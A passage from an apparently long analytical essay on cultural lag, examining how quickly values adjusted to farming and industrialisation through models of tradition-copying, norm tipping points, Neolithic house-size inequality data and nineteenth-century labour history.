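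Change within cohorts need not continue in one direction. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds little difference between American generations but larger differences between survey years. Adults changed their answers over time. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and more conservative again in the early 2000s, before drifting in a liberal direction up to 2022. The shift on same-sex relations may not be permanent either, as Downey's *Sexual morality* notes that opposition has risen a little since 2020. It also shows that disapproval of extramarital sex has barely changed in more than fifty years, although the same people lived through the same changes in work, media and law.

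Old age doesn't rule out change. Danigelis (2007) examined 25 American surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found significant shifts in attitudes within cohorts aged 60 and over as well as among the young. The subject seems to matter more than age. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, used the World Values Survey to compare 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question, they measured how much of the variation birth year alone explained, and how much more they could explain by letting each cohort's average change over time. Birth year accounted for a larger share of the explained variation on topics that people find hard to talk about. Such beliefs may be too central to a person's outlook to revise. People who avoid a subject may also never learn that others have changed their minds.

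Same-sex relations are a hard subject too, but Americans argued about them in public for decades. Such sustained attention can apparently make values change two or three times as fast as they would through cohort replacement alone. Few questions get that much attention, and it is unclear whether a society could give it to dozens at once.

### Why copying pays

Settled habits can leave people with outdated values. The usual explanation for why people still learn this way is that copying their elders takes little effort and often works. Cooks across Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash before grinding it. This helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease common among people who live mainly on maize. For most of history nobody knew this, but anyone who cooked as their parents did got the benefit.

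The same habit is harmful when conditions change. Nunn (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, describes research by the economist David Atkin on Indians who move to another state. Many keep buying the foods they grew up with, even where these are expensive, and the worst affected consume 7 per cent fewer calories than they would if they ate like the locals.

Nunn uses a small mathematical model, which Rogers first published in 1988, to work out how much copying a society should end up with. The world is in one of two states, and each state has a practice that suits it. People in each generation choose one practice for life. The right one is worth β to them and the wrong one −β. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability Δ, after which the two states are equally likely, so half of all shocks leave the state unchanged.

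People who ignore tradition lose κ from their payoff to find out which state they are in. They then always choose correctly, so each gets β − κ. Traditionalists avoid this loss by copying a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. That person may also have copied someone, but the chain of copying leads back to someone who checked the state. The practice is still a good guide if no shock has occurred since that check. After a shock, it is right only half the time, so its average payoff is zero.

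Let x be the share of traditionalists. The chance that the last person to check lived k generations ago is (1 − x) times x^(k − 1), and the chance of no shock since then is (1 − Δ)^k. Adding up over all values of k gives the average payoff of a traditionalist:

β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ))

When traditionalists are rare, copying is a bargain, because nearly everyone they might copy has checked. When everyone is a traditionalist, nobody has checked for a very long time and copying is worth nothing. In between is a point at which copying and checking pay equally well, so neither group gains on the other. Setting the payoff above equal to β − κ gives the share of traditionalists at that point:

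x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

If Δ is as large as κ/β or larger, copying never pays and x* is zero.

The formula also gives the length of the lag. Suppose the state changes when everyone follows the old practice. In the next generation, those who check switch at once, and the traditionalists, a share x* of the population, copy the old practice. In the generation after that, a traditionalist has a chance x* of copying somebody who still follows it, so the share falls to x* squared. After n generations it is x* to the power n, as long as the state doesn't change again. With β at 1 and κ at 0.5, the results are:

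| Chance of a shock per generation (Δ) | Traditionalists (x*) | Still following the old practice after 2 generations | After 5 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 79% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the lowest rate of change, it takes six generations for more than half of a society to adopt the new practice, compared with two at the middle rate. The lag shortens because faster change makes old advice go out of date sooner, which weakens tradition. If people kept the same habits of learning regardless of the rate of change, one would expect the opposite.

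The model also implies that faster change reduces mismatch. Since both kinds of people must do equally well, traditionalists must be wrong a quarter of the time when κ is 0.5. The share of the population following the wrong practice therefore averages 22 per cent in the first row of the table, 14 per cent in the second and zero in the third. But people are no better off, with an average payoff of 0.5 in every row, because the effort of finding out what to choose cancels out the gains from better choices. Easier learning also shortens the lag. Reducing κ from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first row would cut the share of traditionalists from 89 to 56 per cent.

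During a long transition, people also disagree. With 80 per cent traditionalists, a society divides about evenly between the old and new practices after three generations. Nunn points out that many of those on the new side are themselves traditionalists who happened to copy somebody who had switched, so both sides contain people who hold their practice as a matter of conviction. (He adds that nearly 20 per cent would still follow the old practice after ten generations, but the formula gives 11 per cent.)

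Some of the model's assumptions make the lag too long. People in it never copy friends or colleagues of the same age, and they never change practice after their first choice. In real life, a useful practice can spread among peers within months. Outside help can also shorten a transition. In Italy, the children of immigrants from poorer countries were more likely to enter vocational schools than equally able children of Italian-born parents. Nunn attributes this to expectations that suited the parents' home countries, and he cites an experiment in which tutoring and career advice made these children more likely to choose academic schools. In the model, a single intervention like this has lasting effects because later traditionalists copy the people who switched.

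Other assumptions make adjustment look too easy. People who incur κ learn with certainty which practice is right. This is plausible for crops or cooking, but much less so for questions like how to raise children in an economy nobody has lived in before. The state also changes only between generations, so a person who chooses well at twenty is right for life. If conditions changed several times within one lifetime, even people who ignored tradition would soon be out of date.

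A society in the model also takes time to reach its long-run outcome, x*. The share of traditionalists falls only as those who check do better and become more common. A society used to slow change would therefore enter a period of fast change with its old share. With 89 per cent traditionalists, it would adjust slowly at first, however fast the shocks arrived.

### A test with fourteen centuries of weather

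Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested the prediction that people rely less on tradition where conditions change more often. They needed a measure of change that culture could not have influenced, so they used how much the climate varied from one twenty-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, they paired these figures with answers to World Values Survey questions about the importance of tradition.

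Across countries, people whose ancestors lived in less stable climates now attach less importance to tradition. The same pattern appeared among ethnic groups within the same country, so other differences between countries are less likely to explain the result.

The second comparison is now in some doubt. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, checked the published description of the individual-level results against the code that produced them and found several major inconsistencies. Giuliano and Nunn have published a correction, but the replicators say the remaining problems affect a substantial portion of the observations. When they changed the code to match the text, the relationship became "more nuanced". The model's central prediction has some support, but less than the original paper suggested.

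Even if the original result is right, it is only partly good news for a society facing rapid change. It would mean that the weather of the Middle Ages still affects how much people value tradition today, and that the willingness to drop old customs is itself inherited and slow to change. The test compares societies that had many centuries to adapt to their climates, so it is a poor guide to how quickly one society would loosen its traditions if conditions suddenly began to change faster.

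### Norms that nobody wants to break first

In the Rogers model, a person benefits from the right behaviour whatever others do, as a cook benefits from preparing maize correctly. Many norms are different, because the penalty for breaking them depends on how many other people still keep them. Someone who refuses to fight a duel or marries outside their religion may lose friends and customers if most people disapprove, but not if most people no longer care. To avoid such losses, people may keep a norm that hardly any of them want.

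Suppose that a new practice brings each person who adopts it a benefit b, and that breaking the old norm carries a penalty c if everyone else still keeps it. If a share p of people have already switched, the penalty falls to c(1 − p). A person gains by switching when b is larger than c(1 − p), so the tipping point is p = 1 − b/c. If b is a quarter of c, three-quarters of people must switch before the rest will follow. Raising b to three-quarters of c lowers the tipping point to one quarter.

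Suppose b starts at zero and, as conditions change, rises each year by 2 per cent of c. Almost from the start, everyone would be better off if they all switched to the new practice together. But if nobody is willing to go first, nothing happens for fifty years, and then everyone switches. If a quarter of the population adopts the new practice regardless of the disadvantage, the others follow after about 37 years. In both cases an observer would see decades of stability followed by a sudden change.

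The wait in this example depends on how fast the pressure builds, not on how long people live. If b rose ten times faster, the committed quarter would get everyone else to switch in under four years. Norms of this kind could therefore keep pace with a faster economy better than values that change only with a new generation, provided that faster growth makes the benefit of switching rise faster and that people can see when others have switched.

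In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority can overturn an established convention. They randomly assigned volunteers to groups in which everyone could meet everyone else, and had each group interact until it settled on a convention. They varied the share of confederates, who worked with the experimenters to promote a different convention. Minorities that reached a critical size consistently overturned the established convention.

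*The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a summary for general readers in Atlas of Science, reports that a committed minority can change a group's convention once it reaches 25 per cent of the group, and notes that standard economic theory would suggest 51 per cent. The threshold is probably lower because committed people never give way, while everyone else adapts to whomever they have recently met. The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but the 25 per cent figure is less certain to apply elsewhere, because the volunteers had only just formed their convention and had no reason to think it morally right. People who believe in a norm would presumably take more persuading.

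Economists have since studied a case closer to a changing economy. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, participants' preferences changed gradually while pressure to conform still favoured the old norm. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that they used laboratory experiments because history offers many examples of norms that collapsed suddenly but seldom shows whether people had already stopped believing in them. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a stable norm reflects what people want or has lost their support.

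Historical cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. The American workmen's compensation laws that Ogburn studied roughly fit the expected pattern, spreading rapidly from state to state after a long delay. Legislatures may have acted once they saw others do so, but a change in the courts' views could have produced the same pattern. Attitudes to same-sex relations fit less well. After seventeen years of little change, acceptance rose by 1.2 points a year until 2004 and by 1.9 points a year afterwards, which is fast for a moral belief but much too gradual for a tipping point. People risk little disapproval when they give an interviewer their opinion, so they have less reason to wait for others than people who must act in public.

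These reasons for delay can all affect the same value, but they work over different lengths of time and respond to different things:

| Why values are slow to change | Unit of time | What could speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| People form values early and mostly keep them | An adult lifetime, about sixty years | Years of public debate, or persuasion by other people and perhaps by AI systems |
| People copy their elders | A generation, about 25 to 30 years | Cheaper ways to learn what works now, copying from people of the same age, and more frequent change, once people have learned to trust tradition less |
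| People expect others to keep the norm | The time pressure takes to reach the tipping point, which may be decades, followed by a switch within years | A committed minority, smaller penalties for breaking the norm, and open evidence of what others privately think |

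## How long did values take to fit farming?

If values change mainly as one generation replaces another, foragers who became farmers should have had plenty of time to adjust. In south-west Asia, about 1,500 years, or sixty generations, passed between the first cultivation and the first villages that depended mainly on crops. It is hard to tell whether values kept up, because writing appeared there more than 4,000 years after farming began. Archaeologists have to infer early farmers' values from their houses, grain stores and graves, and from much later texts.

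All of this evidence can mislead. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, point out that mourners may furnish a grave to impress others. They prefer houses, whose size depends more on a household's long-term needs. However, *But some were more equal than others*, a study of Neolithic Çatalhöyük in Turkey, leaves building size out of its comparison of households, along with other data that are hard to interpret or seem only weakly related to a household's standing. Even a perfect record of who owned what would not show whether people approved of the distribution.

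### From the first villages to written law

The dates below are rounded and apply to south-west Asia, and specialists would place several of them centuries earlier or later. The last column divides each interval by 909 years, Hanson's estimate of the farming economy's doubling time. In his fit, farming overtook foraging worldwide only around 4900 BC, so in the earlier rows a doubling just means 909 years.

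| Stage | Approximate date | Years since the previous stage | Farming-era doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers settle in one place | 12,500 BC | – | – |
| Cultivation of wild cereals | 9500 BC | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Domesticated crops | 8500 BC | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Villages that depend on farming | 8000 BC | 500 | 0.6 |
| Lasting inequality between households | 6000 to 3500 BC | 2,000 to 4,500 | 2.2 to 5.0 |
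| States | 3300 BC | 200 to 2,700 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Written law | 2100 BC | 1,200 | 1.3 |

Settled life came well before farming. The oldest houses surveyed in *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* (Chelazzi and Lawrence, 2026) stood at Hayonim Cave between 13,100 and 11,500 BC. People later grew wild cereals for about a thousand years before the plants became domesticated, meaning that the ripe seeds stayed on the stalk until harvest.

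The date for farming villages is based on Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, whose figures imply that farming became common in northern Mesopotamia in about 8000 BC. The date for inequality is a wide range because Kerig and colleagues found no marked rise in inequality in the first 2,000 years of farming, while most of Asia's highest-ranking settlements appear in Kohler's data only after about 4,500 years.

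The oldest surviving law code is that of Ur-Nammu, king of the Mesopotamian city of Ur. People may have followed similar rules for centuries before a scribe recorded them, so a text shows only that a rule existed by the time it was written down.

### What house sizes record

The fullest evidence is about how much inequality people lived with. Archaeologists usually measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the houses in a settlement are the same size and approaches 1 when one household has nearly all the space. A hamlet with four houses of 20 square metres and one of 60 has a Gini of 0.23. Enlarging the biggest house to 105 square metres raises the Gini to 0.37.

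Kohler and colleagues compiled the sizes of 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites around the world. They dated each site by how long before or after farming became common in its area:

| Years since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

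In the first 1,500 years of farming, or about 1.7 doublings, inequality was only slightly higher than before farming. It then rose by about a third in the next period. Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality’s deep roots in human prehistory* (2025) attributes the rise to population growth, competition for land and the development of hierarchical settlements.

However, the table doesn't follow any one society through time, because its rows cover different places. Central Mexico supplies nearly a third of the sites in the third row, and Britain, mostly under Roman rule, supplies nearly two-thirds of those in the fourth.

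Kerig and colleagues used the same database to look more closely at the early period. In nine regions, they compared inequality in house size in the 2,000 years before and after three innovations became common: growing crops, keeping herds and using animals to pull ploughs and carts. For every innovation and region, the 90 per cent range of plausible effects on inequality included zero. Inequality showed weak signs of rising after crops and falling after herding and ploughing. Some regions, such as the Andes, had too few sites to rule out a real change.

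Inequality rose in some farming settlements and not in others, so this long delay may not have been a cultural lag in which foragers' ideas of equality survived for fifteen centuries after they had stopped foraging. Kohler and colleagues found a typical Gini slightly below 0.25 in villages outside any hierarchy of larger and smaller settlements, whether or not the people farmed. Nearly all of the increase occurred in settlements within such hierarchies. Inequality also tended to be higher where land, rather than labour, limited how much people could grow. These and other measured conditions explain only about a third of the variation between sites.

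South-west Asia shows the same contrast. Chelazzi and Lawrence measured 1,852 buildings at 80 sites and found an average Gini of 0.28 in the simplest societies and 0.43 in states and empires. But within states and empires, settlements smaller than 10 hectares averaged only 0.29, while larger ones averaged 0.55 and Babylon reached 0.84. Thousands of years after farming began, houses in small settlements ruled by states or empires were still about as equal as those in independent villages.

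Inequality did not always increase in the long run, either. Two Greek towns of the fourth century BC, Halieis and Olynthos, had Gini coefficients of 0.10 and 0.18, although people in the region had farmed for about 6,000 years. Part of Olynthos followed a planned grid.

In *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues (2025) studied a plain in central Europe that farmers reached around 6000 BC. House sizes there were no more unequal in the Bronze Age than in the Neolithic, although only 11 of the measured sites date from the Bronze Age. Inequality in grave goods was also similar, with an average Gini of 0.73 around 5200 BC and 0.75 around 1000 BC. These figures are higher than those for houses partly because many people were buried with nothing.

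Duffy and colleagues think people in the basin kept inequality down by burying valuables with the dead, putting spare labour into communal ditches, and moving away when a few families became too powerful. It took at least 5,000 years, or 5.5 doublings, for large inherited differences in wealth to become more widespread.

But equal houses don't prove that people valued equality. Kohler and colleagues suggest that small communities may have rejected conspicuous differences, but also that early crops may have produced too little surplus for much inequality. Kerig and colleagues describe a third possibility from New Guinea, where "big men" in communities that farmed intensively owned more pigs and shell valuables than others but gained their standing by giving them away. They did not build markedly larger houses, so an archaeologist measuring floor areas would miss most of their wealth.

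### Property and farming together

In Ogburn's scheme, a new technique usually comes first and the custom that suits it follows. Private property may not have followed farming. If a band of twenty foragers shares all its food equally, someone who clears, weeds and guards a plot gets only a twentieth of the extra grain, and so has little reason to farm. But foragers also have little reason to adopt private property before they farm, because they can't fence in wild herds such as gazelles.

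In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), Bowles and Choi simulated how people could have escaped this trap. Their simulated people live in many small groups and either forage or farm. Some share their food, some keep what they produce, and others share but join together against anyone who refuses to. People tend to copy those who are doing better. Groups sometimes fight, and the winners' customs can then replace the losers'.

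In the simulations, farming and private property occasionally emerged together even though farming was at first no more productive than foraging. Crops, houses and tame animals are easy to mark out and defend, which made ownership workable, and groups that recognised ownership had an advantage. The change was rare, which is consistent with the few places where people invented farming independently.

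On this account, neither the norm nor the technique could spread far without the other, so it makes little sense to ask how many years the norm lagged behind. The simulation shows only that such a joint origin is possible. Some of the norms may be older than farming. Dow and Reed (2023), in *The economics of early inequality*, argue that inequality began between places with better and worse resources, as people in good locations kept outsiders away, sometimes by force. They think this became important when foragers settled down, before anyone farmed.

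In Kohler's data, some fishing and foraging villages on the north-west coast of North America had Gini coefficients as high as 0.38, which supports the idea that inequality does not require farming. If settled foragers already defended their property, the first farmers had less to adjust to than a comparison with wandering bands suggests.

### Gods who punish

Texts might show more directly whether a belief came before or after the conditions that suited it. Some researchers have proposed that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing came before large societies and made them possible by helping strangers trust one another.

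Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, a paper in *Nature*. Belief in supernatural powers that enforced morality usually appeared after a society had already become large. The researchers used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information, to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years on 51 measures of social complexity and four of this belief.

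Whitehouse and colleagues' result depended on how they handled gaps in the record. Beheim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 490 of the 801 entries on such gods, or 61 per cent, were blank. The original analysis had counted every blank as evidence that people did not believe in these gods. Since small early societies often left no writing, this alone could make the belief seem to have begun late. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021.

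Several of them later joined a new analysis that used more detailed information about beliefs. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) again found that belief in supernatural punishment had not caused societies to become complex. Warfare between societies, supported by resources from farming and herding, seemed to have encouraged both, and they did not conclude that complexity had caused the belief. Even if this is right, it doesn't give a lag in years, because belief in a god may be far older than the first text that mentions it.

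### Slow change or slow adjustment?

A slow change in values does not prove that values adjust slowly. If the conditions that favour a new value develop over thousands of years, even people who adjust quickly will take thousands of years to adopt it fully.

Adjustment time is how long values take to close about 63 per cent of a gap once conditions stop changing. Suppose that growing pressure on land steadily increases the advantage of private fields over shared ones for 3,000 years. Values with an adjustment time of 50 years would trail this change by about 50 years, and values with an adjustment time of 500 years would trail it by up to about 500. In both cases an archaeologist would see a change that took roughly 3,000 years, and could tell the two apart only by dating both the pressure on land and the change in values to within a few centuries.

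Archaeologists can seldom date the beginning and end of a lag. Kerig and colleagues, for example, date a site by the midpoint of its occupation. Ogburn had noticed a similar problem with industrial accidents, because the beginning and end of a lag are hard to place when conditions change gradually.

Conditions do seem to have changed slowly. Kerig and colleagues find no sign that land was scarce during the first two millennia of farming. A family that disliked its neighbours' claims could clear a field elsewhere, so strict rules about who owned and inherited land would have brought little benefit. Large settlements that ranked above their neighbours generally developed later, as populations grew. Living standards also rose slowly. Chelazzi and Lawrence estimate that a typical house in a one-hectare settlement covered 17 square metres in the Neolithic and 42 in the Iron Age, several thousand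 years later.

The pattern of inequality also suggests that customs followed these conditions. Inequality stayed low for thousands of years in villages outside any hierarchy, whereas we would expect it to have eventually risen in most villages if old values had been holding back a change that farming itself required. Kohler and colleagues rated land pressure from farming practices such as terracing and irrigation, not from house sizes, so the link between land pressure and inequality is not circular. But their periods are 1,500 years long, long enough to hide a lag of several centuries.

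Some evidence points to a real lag. Kohler and colleagues infer that the growth of larger societies interfered with older ways of enforcing equality, which suggests that people had tried to keep them. But resisting inequality doesn't necessarily mean that people's values were a poor fit for farming. The farmers of the Carpathian Basin got by for 5,000 years while repeatedly breaking up hierarchies, so it is hard to call their customs out of date just because kings later ruled elsewhere.

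Many values may not have needed to change. Ogburn cites the sociologist Leonard Hobhouse's attempt to match the institutions of simpler societies to how they made a living. The connection did not appear to be very strong. For example, women's standing could be high or low among both hunters and farmers.

Where farming spread by migration, a region's values could also change without anyone there changing their own. Kohler and colleagues note that farmers moving in from the south-east displaced Europe's foragers fairly quickly. The newcomers presumably brought customs that already suited farming. In such places, when farmers' values appear depends on how fast people moved and multiplied, not on how fast foragers changed their minds.

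### Was lag a problem only of modern times?

The early history of farming partly supports Ogburn's view that cultural lag is a problem of modern times. In south-west Asia, a thousand years or more often separated one major stage of farming's development from the next. Even if each stage had caused a lag of several centuries, most people would have lived with few lags at once.

But the claim is about how often lags arose, not how long each one lasted. One cause of lag that Ogburn identified is that some customs are only distantly connected with how people make a living. He thought this cause would operate in any society, and wrote that it would apply equally to a change from hunting to keeping animals and to a change from farming to industry.

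A people who moved or took up a new way of life could also face sudden change while the world economy hardly grew. Ogburn's example is the Hebrews' difficulty in giving up nomadic customs. It is weak evidence for a lag, because scribes wrote much of the Old Testament account centuries after the events it describes, and many archaeologists now think the early Israelites came largely from the local population.

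The Book of Jeremiah contains a more specific case, set around 600 BC. The Rechabites lived in tents and refused to build houses, sow seed or plant vineyards, because an ancestor named Jonadab had forbidden it. The Second Book of Kings places Jonadab in the ninth century, so the rule would have lasted about 250 years. But farming was already well established among the Israelites by Jonadab's time, so the rule may have been a protest against settled life rather than a nomadic custom that had outlived its use.

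Ogburn also mentions anthropologists' accounts of how the customs of Plains Indians changed after they acquired horses, and how those of the Chukchee of Siberia changed when they turned from hunting seals to breeding reindeer. He didn't measure a lag in either case. But changes like these are better tests of adjustment time than the origin of farming, because the new way of life can arrive within a few generations and observers can sometimes date it.

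The evidence sets only a loose upper limit on how long values took to fit farming itself. If unequal private wealth suited farming from the start, customs took perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 years to begin adjusting, or about two doublings of the farming economy. If it suited farming only once land became scarce and settlements formed hierarchies, customs may have adjusted within a few generations. The house data fit the second reading better, but the dating is too coarse to confirm it.

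Even if we knew exactly how long early farmers' values took to adjust, the figure might not apply to a faster economy. In the Rogers model, people rely more on tradition when change is rare, as it was for early farmers, and so they adjust more slowly.

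## How long did values take to fit industry, and did faster growth shorten the wait?

Industry is a better test than farming of how long values take to adjust, because people kept records as it spread. Historians know when the first mills opened, when parliaments passed laws about them and, from the 1930s, what people told pollsters. Britain's economy grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year between the 1770s and the 1840s, so it doubled about every 47 years, nearly twenty times as fast as Hanson's farming economy. If values had adjusted faster to match, they would have taken decades rather than centuries.

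The start of a lag is still partly a matter of judgement. A reasonable date for Britain is 1771, when Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire.

### Working by the clock

Before factories, people in England worked hard at harvest and less regularly the rest of the year. Few did paid work on more than 200 to 220 days a year. By the 1830s, up to 320 days was closer to the norm, according to the economic historian Voth in *Culture and the Great Escape*. One engine or water wheel drove a whole mill, and each step of production depended on the others, so one missing worker could hold up everyone. A nineteenth-century cotton manufacturer said that a labourer who puts down his spade idles eighteen pence worth of capital, while a mill hand who leaves idles £100,000 worth. Employers enforced punctuality with fines. At Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, a worker who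 arrived 15 minutes late lost half a day's pay.

In *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), the historian E. P. Thompson argued that factory work led people to think of time as something they spent, like money, rather than passed. He described the change as taking three generations. Employers taught the first generation of factory workers to keep time, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third, having accepted the clock as the measure of work, went on strike for overtime pay. Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day in 1847, 76 years after the cotton mill at Cromford opened.

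It is less clear that workers' values had changed than that their behaviour had. Voth describes two arguments by the economic historian Gregory Clark. In one, workers wanted strict employers because they struggled to keep to a demanding schedule by themselves, which would mean they had accepted the goal before they acquired the habit. The other is based on textile mills, where by 1910 one English worker did as much as four or five workers in China, India, Greece or Japan on nearly identical machines. Clark attributes this to what workers wanted from a job, but Voth points out that badly fed people might have been unable to work at the English pace.

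The adjustment also began long before 1771. Towns put up public clocks from the thirteenth century, and by the late eighteenth even craftsmen and farmers could afford a watch. Schools, churches and armies had been drilling people in obedience and punctuality for generations, though not for the benefit of factory owners. Prussia introduced tax-funded schooling for boys in 1763. Birth (2022), in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, argues that Thompson misunderstood how pre-industrial societies reckoned time and so gave an incomplete picture of the transition. If people had already been learning clock time for centuries, the full adjustment took much longer than 76 years, but most of it came before the factories and so was not a lag behind them.

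### Children in the mills

Children had always worked, usually on farms or at home with parents who taught them what they would need as adults. Ogburn thought farm families had managed children's work well enough without special laws. In the early mills, people typically worked 12 to 14 hours a day, six days a week, and overseers beat children for small offences.

Parliament restricted the hours of pauper apprentices in 1802 and barred children under nine from cotton mills in 1819, but neither law was effectively enforced. The Factory Act of 1833 limited younger children to 48 hours a week and created paid inspectors. The wait for that act was 62 years if counted from the opening of the Cromford mill in 1771, or 31 if the need became clear only when Parliament first acted. England made schooling compulsory in 1880, which removed most young children from full-time work.

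Ogburn listed child labour laws, compulsory schooling, playgrounds, vocational training and social insurance as adjustments that came late. He admitted that the delay was hard to measure in each case, and relied on the observation that few people would call any of them prompt.

### When wages trailed output

Workers also waited a long time for higher pay. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. He called these decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker.

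Other historians dispute the size of the gap. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue that estimates based on daily wages assume too short a working year for the industrial period, and so understate what people earned. If they are right, workers gained more than Allen thought, but partly by working about a hundred more days a year.

The pause is a doubtful case of cultural lag. In Allen's explanation, the new industry needed a great deal of capital, which came out of profits, and wages rose once enough capital had built up. On this account, wages would have trailed even if customs had adjusted immediately, because economic conditions took sixty years to change. Law did play some part, since forming a trade union was a crime until 1824.

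### Married women's work

Customs about married women's work took longer to change. On a farm, Ogburn wrote, the family was a business, and a wife who spun, wove, sewed and prepared food contributed about as much as her husband. Factories then took over much of her work, leaving many city women with little productive work at home or with whatever factory job they happened to find. Ogburn favoured a somewhat wider life for women outside the home, and suggested that those in industry might need maternity insurance and special rules on hours. He called the vote, which American women had won two years earlier, only a minor step.

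In 1922 this change had hardly begun. *Cultural Change as Learning* (Fernández, 2011) uses census records to track white married American women aged 25 to 44 who did not live on farms. About 2 per cent of them worked for pay in 1880, and only about 6 per cent in 1920. The share reached about 21 per cent in 1950 and 72.5 per cent in 1990, then levelled off. Opinion moved in a similar way. Fewer than 20 per cent of people polled in 1945 approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, but by 1998 fewer than 20 per cent disapproved.

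Fernández explains both changes as the result of learning. Women in her model know what they could earn, but they don't know how much a job might damage their marriage or their children in the long run. They learn the answer only when it is too late to choose again. A woman therefore works if

((h + f)^(1 − γ) − h^(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) > l + E(β)

The left side is the benefit of adding her earnings f to her husband's earnings h, and γ sets how quickly extra income loses its value to her. On the right, l is her dislike of working, which varies from woman to woman, and E(β) is the long-run harm she expects. The true harm β is either high or low.

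Each woman inherits a private hint from her mother and has a rough idea of how many women worked in the previous generation. The second clue is useful because, if the harm is low, the private hints are more encouraging on average, and more women work. Let A be the share who would work if the harm were low and B the share if it were high, and let σ measure how inaccurately people observe the true share. If the harm is low, then by Bayes' rule the log odds in favour of "low" rise by an average of (A − B)²/(2σ²) each period.

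Fernández estimates σ at 0.055, using ten-year periods. If A and B differ by one percentage point, someone who sees a 9 per cent chance that the harm is low will raise that to only 9.1 per cent after a decade. If A and B differ by ten points, the same person will go from 9 to 34 per cent.

When few women are close to undecided about working, as in 1880, people learn little from women's choices. As more women come near that point, their choices become more informative and beliefs change quickly. Once nearly all the women who could be persuaded are working, there is little left to learn. The share of women who work therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

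In this model, faster growth can shorten the wait. Higher wages bring more women close to the point where they could choose either way about working, so the next generation learns more from what they do. Fernández estimates that this effect of wages on beliefs produced over half of the rise in married women's work between 1970 and 1990.

She chose the model's parameters to match figures from 1980 to 2000, including the finding that women whose mothers had worked were 13 per cent more likely to work themselves. She then ran the model from 1880. Its typical error is six or seven percentage points, judging from the total error she reports. It predicts too few working women from 1930 to 1970, perhaps because it leaves out household appliances and falling discrimination. The median woman in the model puts the chance that work does little harm at 9 per cent in 1880, 26 per cent in 1960 and 84 per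 cent in 1980. The predicted approval of working wives follows the trend in the polls but is about ten points too high.

The model also estimates that about 63 per cent of married women would have worked in 1880, rather than 2 per cent, if women had known from the start that the harm was low. By this estimate, the custom took 110 years to catch up with the economy. But if married women's work became practical only when homes had electricity and appliances, in about 1930, the lag was closer to 60 years.

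The evidence for learning is weaker than the fit suggests. Fernández tried a version without learning, in which only wages change. With parameters set to match how wives responded to wages in 2000, it predicted far too many working women before 1990. But with the parameters that fitted the curve best, it had less than half the error of the learning model. The case for learning therefore depends on how well estimates from 2000 describe women in 1900, and Fernández concedes that there is no direct evidence that learning changed attitudes.

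American states that sent a larger share of their men to the Second World War had more women working in 1950, and in the next generation too. Learning would explain this pattern, but so would an earlier proposal by Fernández and two colleagues that the sons of working mothers are happier to marry women who work.

If she is right about learning, this kind of lag is hard to shorten. A farmer can test a new crop in one season, but finding out how a mother's job affects her children's adult lives means waiting until the children grow up.

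### Values formed in youth

From the 1970s, researchers could compare the values of whole generations directly. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart based his account of value change on two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people care most about whatever is in short supply, so those who lack food or safety put food or safety first. According to the socialisation hypothesis, people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in. Together, the hypotheses imply that prosperity changes the priorities of people who are young when it arrives, while older people keep the priorities they formed in poorer times.

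Inglehart asked people to choose two of four goals for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who picked the first two materialists and those who picked the last two postmaterialists. In surveys of six West European countries in 1970 and 1971, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall, but the two groups were roughly equal in size among the youngest people. About thirty years later they were roughly equal in the whole population, as one would expect if the young had kept their priorities and the old had died.

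The theory implies a lag of about three decades. If people settle their priorities at 15 and adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, the average adult is 48, and a society's average priorities reflect the conditions of 33 years earlier. Western Europe's economy doubled about every 15 years between 1950 and the early 1970s, so its values would have been about two doublings out of date. Faster growth would not shorten the 33 years, and it would widen the difference between the world in which people formed their values and the one they lived in.

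### Did the economy change first?

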